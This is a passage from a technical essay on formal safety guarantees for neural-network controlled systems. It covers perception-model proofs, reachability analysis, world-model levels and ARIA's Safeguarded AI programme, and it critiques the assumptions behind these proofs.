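Some of the assumptions suit airports and roads well. Runway markings and traffic signs are flat and have standard dimensions, though snow can hide a marking and a collision can bend a sign. The camera's focal length and image centre must match the model, and a knock or a change of lens could alter them. Each target must also be fully visible from a bounded set of poses, so the guarantee no longer holds if the aircraft leaves that set.

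Requiring black-and-white images is a stronger restriction. In the sign experiments, software added up brightness changes over 100 milliseconds, averaged ten such frames, applied a threshold and deleted small specks. The proof covers only what happens after these steps. Glare or shadow can alter the resulting image, and the noise term covers the error only if few enough pixels are wrong. If the detector allows for noise by accepting images that nearly match the GGM's, it may also accept something that only resembles a runway. Santa Cruz and colleagues note that ruling this out requires an extra assumption about every other object's image.

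The constant δ is estimated from sampled poses, and its value is 0 because no two of those poses gave the same image. Sampling can't rule out such a pair, and the true δ must be above zero because a movement too small to affect any pixel leaves the image unchanged. Santa Cruz and colleagues make this point when they explain why they cannot require a unique pose for each image.

The underestimate matters little by itself. The true pose is one of the poses that produce the image, so the derivation also works with ξ in place of the other pose, and δ drops out. The argument then depends entirely on L_dec, which Santa Cruz and colleagues set to 1 without deriving it. As a camera moves smoothly, a black-and-white image stays the same for a while, and then an arbitrarily small movement changes at least one pixel completely. No finite L_dec allows such a jump. The theorem's condition therefore fails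 wherever the image changes, and the published figures are not yet proved for all poses. The detector also relies on L_dec.

The gap looks repairable. The proof could replace L_dec·η with the largest change in the image between any pose and its nearest grid pose. This change is finite, and a reachability calculation could bound it, though perhaps not tightly. Testing is a poor substitute for a proof. The synthetic comparisons used poses from the grid, so they don't test the spaces between grid points. In an earlier draft, the errors at a million random poses were all within that draft's bound, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a larger error at an untested pose.

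### Learned cameras and perception contracts

Other groups have trained generative networks to produce plausible camera images from a state, then joined the generator to the controller and verified the pair. These generators can reproduce grass, clouds and worn paint, whose geometry nobody could write out, but the proof covers only the images the generator can make. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that developers have only tested on samples whether such models match the real camera. A GGM also needs checking against a real camera, but its parameters have physical meanings, so an engineer can measure the focal length or the width of a stripe and correct the model.

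Perception contracts don't require a model of the camera. A contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. The real perception system's estimates must always fall in M(x), and the vehicle must stay safe whenever they do. The second condition must be proved. Li and colleagues establish the first statistically, by running the perception system on samples and using a standard inequality to bound how often it breaks the contract. Estimating the compliance rate to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence takes about 34,500 samples.

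This approach works on perception software far too complicated for a verifier, and it can take lighting into account. Li and colleagues applied it to a landing system that guides an aircraft from 2,300 metres out, and to a racing drone in a photorealistic simulator. Their method searches for the conditions under which the system is safe, and it identified a low sun as a possible cause of failure. None of the Irvine papers models the sun. But at 25 frames a second, 99% compliance still leaves one bad frame every four seconds on average, and the figure holds only for conditions like those sampled. Li and colleagues say the geometric approach gives strong guarantees but requires expert modelling for each application.

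The two approaches could be combined. A valid GGM bound is itself a contract in which M(x) is the set of poses within the certified error of x. This contract would hold for every image the model covers, rather than for a measured fraction of images.

### From runway markings to harm

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | Safety specification |
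|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The judgement of a pool of people |
| 2 | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want |

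A limit on pose error belongs at level 3. It is formal and a person can read it, but it covers one quantity for one target. (The GGM itself is part of the world model, since it describes how the physical scene becomes an image.)

Geometry was enough because the US Federal Aviation Administration had already published the dimensions of runway markings, and the GGM's corners come from that standard. Harm has no equivalent standard. A surgeon and an attacker can make the same cut but differ in consent and consequences, which polygons cannot describe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the AI believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree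 about borderline cases.

They suggest several approaches. Formal definitions of harm based on causation exist, though they are hard to apply in general. For a particular task, a narrower rule may be enough, such as traffic law and collision avoidance for a car, or a cap on the toxicity of molecules for an automated laboratory. Often a proxy can replace the difficult concept. A warehouse robot could be required to stay two metres from every person, which is stricter than never harming anyone but much easier to define. Developers could also use several specifications at once, in case one of them is wrong.

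Level 4 addresses this with learned predicates. The rule is still written in logic, but a neural network learns the meaning of a term such as "person" from examples. This makes far more rules expressible, but it also brings back a harder version of the runway problem. The proof about the robot holds in practice only where the network identifies people correctly, and people, unlike runways, have no standard dimensions to check it against.

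## What the proofs assume about physical dynamics

A bound on a network's steering command or position estimate applies to a single instant. To show that a vehicle stays out of danger, a verifier has to use the equations of motion to calculate where each command takes the vehicle, then do the same for the command the controller issues from that new position.

### Building a closed-loop proof

A controller and the machine it steers form a closed loop, because each repeatedly affects the other. As before, N is the network and f is the law that gives the machine's next state.

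The verifier starts with a set of possible initial states. It bounds the commands that N could output anywhere in that set, then passes the states and commands through f to get a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for each new set. If none of the first n sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for n steps, but the proof does not cover later steps.

Each computed set is usually larger than the true reachable set, and the excess carries into the next step. For example, a cart on a track might start at a position x between −1 and 1, with a controller that always commands a move of −x/2. The position then halves at every step. Interval arithmetic treats the move as independent of x, so it adds the move's range, −1/2 to 1/2, to the range of x and gives −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the computed range is about ±58, while the cart is within 0.001 of the centre.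 Keeping the command as a linear function of x solves this, since x − x/2 is x/2.

The shape of the sets causes another kind of growth. Suppose each step rotates every state by 45 degrees about the origin, and the verifier stores each set as an upright box. A rotated square needs a box √2 times as wide to hold it. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces both kinds of excess, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving every range makes 4 pieces with two variables and 131,072 with seventeen.

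Instead of stepping the system forward, some proofs use a Lyapunov function, a measure V of distance from the goal that falls at every step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check such a function with the verifier that won VNN-COMP. For the cart, V(x) = x² works, because each step cuts it to a quarter. One query about a single step then covers all future time if the cart starts in a region it cannot leave while V is falling. Someone still has to find V, and the query still contains f.

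### A robot with a laser scanner

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sun, Khedr and Shoukry set out to compute every starting state from which a robot is guaranteed never to hit an obstacle. The robot moves in a plane, and its controller is a ReLU network that reads distances from a laser scanner. The motion is linear, with the next state given by As + Bu, where s is the state, u is the command, and A and B are fixed matrices. Two state variables give the position, and the method allows any number of others, such as velocities.

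A laser reading jumps when the beam slides off one obstacle and onto another. Sun and colleagues deal with this by drawing a line back from every obstacle corner along every beam direction, which divides the floor plan into regions. Within a region, each beam hits the same edge, so the readings are exactly a linear function of position plus a constant. With 12 corners and 298 beams, their program found 142,487 regions in 87 seconds.

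The method then divides the other state variables into a finite grid of cells. For each pair of cells, a solver checks whether any state in one could move to the other in a single step. The program marks the cells that touch an obstacle as unsafe, then repeatedly marks any cell that might lead to an unsafe one until it finds no more. A robot that starts in any remaining cell is safe at every later step. Within the model, the method never accepts an unsafe start, but it may reject a safe one, because a cell can appear to allow a move that no state in it would make.

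The experiments time these stages separately and do not give a safe set for a complete robot. Preparing one region for a network with 80 hidden units took about two minutes on average. At that rate, 142,487 regions would take nearly seven months on one computer, though smaller regions tend to be quicker. Deeper networks took much longer. A network with three hidden layers and only 62 units took three and a half hours for one region.

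The guarantee also assumes that the scanner has no noise and always faces the same way, that the obstacles never move, and that nothing disturbs the robot. It covers the robot's position only at each time step, so a fast robot could pass through a thin wall between two steps without violating the guarantee.

### Linear systems with TLL controllers

The cell method must analyse an arbitrary ReLU network repeatedly. Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, kept the linear dynamics and restricted the controller to a two-level lattice (TLL) network, whose linear pieces are easy to list. On each piece the next state is a linear function of the current one, so the exact set of next states is a union of flat-sided shapes. With N linear functions, n state variables and one command, the bound on the number of shapes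 grows as N^(2n). Doubling N multiplies the bound by 16 with two state variables and by 1,024 with five.

Their practical tool, L-TLLBox, computes a box around the set instead. It cuts the current set into cubes until FastBATLLNN shows that the command hardly varies within each one. It then applies the dynamics to the cubes and encloses the results in one box. At each step the box is within a chosen tolerance of the tightest possible box, but carrying boxes from one step to the next still adds the kind of excess seen in the 45-degree example.

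Ferlez and Shoukry compared L-TLLBox with NNV, an established tool for general networks, on 40 TLL networks with two state variables and one command over three time steps. L-TLLBox finished all 40 problems, while NNV finished 11 within the limit of four days per problem. On those 11, L-TLLBox was between 32 and 5,392 times faster, and its final boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's. The matrices A and B were random, so the test measures speed and tightness but does not show that any real machine is safe.

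### Half-Cheetah, one second before a fall

The most complex of the group's three cases uses Half-Cheetah, a running robot that exists only in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It has 17 state variables and 6 motor commands. Albool and Shoukry trained a Bernstein network with 128 hidden units to control it and ran it 50 times. The robot fell in 8 runs, and they analysed 5 of the falls. For each, they used BernBRS to find which states up to 20 steps (one second) earlier lead to a fall.

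BernBRS cannot analyse the simulator's code, so Albool and Shoukry replaced each simulator step with a linear approximation. They built it by measuring how the next state changes when each variable or command changes slightly from its value along the path to the fall. Because the approximate motion is linear, they could merge 20 rounds of control and motion into one Bernstein network with 40 layers and 3,360 units. The merged network matches the linearised loop except for rounding error.

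They ran BernBRS 200 times, on boxes of states around the recorded ones. The wider boxes allowed the robot's pitch to differ by up to 0.16 radians and its forward speed by up to 1.6 metres per second. Every run produced a set of states certain to end in a fall and a set certain not to, though either set can be empty. No sampled state contradicted these results. The runs took 12.4 hours of GPU time in total.

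These certificates apply to the linearised loop. Albool and Shoukry state that the certificates guarantee nothing about MuJoCo or a physical robot, and they list changes in contact as one possible source of error. The ground exerts no force on a foot just above it, but a strong force on a foot slightly lower. A linear approximation made on one side of that change can be badly wrong on the other.

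In one of their numerical checks, state values in the linearised loop reached about a million, although the variables are heights, angles and speeds in metres, radians and seconds. No running robot could reach such values within a second, so in that part of the box the proof is about an approximation that no longer describes a robot.

Albool and Shoukry also restarted MuJoCo from sampled states from which BernBRS had certified that the robot would fall, to see whether the simulated robot fell too. These runs can expose a mismatch, but agreement on samples does not extend the proof to the simulator. Extending it to MuJoCo would require a bound on the linearisation error at every state, and extending it to a physical robot would also require a bound on MuJoCo's error.

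### When a verified system fails

Shoukry gave the risk of such a mismatch as one of his motives for the *CAREER* project. The project's objectives included "blame analysis" of verified systems that fail anyway and identifying the environments in which an AI-controlled system is not safe to operate.

If a verified machine crashes, either the proof or the verifier contains an error, or one of the assumptions was false. The machine may have started outside the permitted set, the wind may have exceeded its limit, the sensor may have measured the state incorrectly, or the machine may have moved differently from the model. If the machine logs its states and commands, an engineer can check the log after a crash to find the first step that differs from the prediction of f. This helps to prevent later failures.

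A guarantee can also account for model error from the start. In *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, Sun and Shoukry (2022) combined an approximate model of a robot with an error term learned from data. Their model predicts a probability distribution over next states instead of a single state, and they tried the method on a real robotic vehicle. The guarantee still depends on the learned error matching the real error, which is hard to ensure in conditions the data do not cover.

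### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
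| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A sound abstraction may leave out detail, but it must allow for everything the real system can do. Sun and colleagues proved that their finite list of cells is a sound abstraction of the linear equations, but not that the equations are a sound abstraction of a robot. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers build by hand to reach level 4 or 5, but none of the three here meets the definition of level 4. They are closer to level 3 because an expert can inspect every equation, though they lack the account of uncertainty that level 3 includes.

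If the world model might be wrong, the guarantee should be weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For n = 1,000, this is about 0.37 when ε is 0.001 and about 0.999 when ε is 0.000001. At Half-Cheetah's 20 steps per second, 1,000 steps last 50 seconds. Over an hour, the value falls to about 0.93 even with the smaller ε.

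The formula requires ε to bound the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If ε bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step, and errors can be related in any way, the guaranteed minimum is 1 − nε, which is still 0.999 in the second case but zero in the first. Both figures are lower bounds, since a modelling error does not always lead to harm.

The value of ε also needs evidence. Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that ε is at most one in a million takes about 3 million independent steps without an error, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. If any deviation from the predicted state counts as an error, an equation that predicts one exact state is wrong at almost every step, so its ε is close to 1. The model therefore has to predict a set of states, with a margin for wind, friction and anything else it leaves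 out.

A wider margin makes ε smaller but the reachable sets larger. If a gust can move the cart by up to 0.1 at each step, the range of possible positions settles at ±0.2 instead of shrinking to zero. A stable system like this one can tolerate modest errors indefinitely, but in an unstable system the errors grow, and the reachable set may soon include a crash.

### People and open environments

Engineers are familiar with margins of this kind, but guaranteed safe AI is also meant to cover systems that deal with people, economies and ecosystems. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex, and in places too chaotic, to model accurately enough, even in principle.

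Their own paper contains much of the supporting evidence. Perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. People also adapt to machines. Drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and a model fitted before that change would be wrong. Powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. They also acknowledge that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

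They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and the verifier can take that into account. This keeps the guarantee from being overstated, but if the uncertainty about people is large, the proved bound on harm may be too weak to justify using the system.

They also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate models of the world are possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. Even if the AI had an accurate model, people might not be able to read or check it.

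Another reply is that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on testing alone. But it does not show that every strategy needs equally demanding beliefs. For example, a robot in a fenced area needs a much simpler model than one on a street.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose nondeterministic models of people. Such a model lists the things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier checks that the system is safe whichever one happens. This works well if the set is small. A pedestrian who can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 6 metres after three seconds, and a car that had to avoid that whole circle could hardly use a city street. The problem is harder for a chatbot. If the model allows a reader to do anything after reading a reply,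 no reply is provably safe. The model has to specify how the reply changes what the reader is likely to do, which again requires predicting people.

AI could do much of the modelling. Language models can already write probabilistic programs that describe a system, and experts could audit those programs. Dalrymple and colleagues think this could produce models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, and they see predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges. They also suggest mixing levels, with strict models for sensors and engines and looser ones for social effects, though a guarantee about a social outcome would still depend on the looser models.

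### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has been applying these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first directed. The original plan included using frontier AI to help experts build what ARIA called "best-in-class mathematical models of real-world complex dynamics". A "gatekeeper" would use such models and proofs to control what other AI systems could do.

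In November 2025 ARIA stopped its search for a team to develop the specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking models and proofs.

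Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She has shifted the programme's focus to society's resilience to AI risks. By May the tools side was fully funded, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

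World models remain central to the plan. Ammann wants a common language for systems that mix software, continuous motion, chance and neural networks, including uncertainty that can't be given a probability. According to the thesis, a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. It proposes training AI to find certificates such as Lyapunov functions, which are much easier to check than to find. It also calls for comparing observations with the model while the system runs, which could catch a mismatch before it causes a failure.

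The first applications will be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The stated reasons were urgency and the faster feedback in information technology. The choice also makes the world model easier to build, because the rules of a programming language and a processor determine most of what a firewall does. Ammann's longer-term examples include balancing energy grids and designing clinical trials, which depend on weather, demand and patients.
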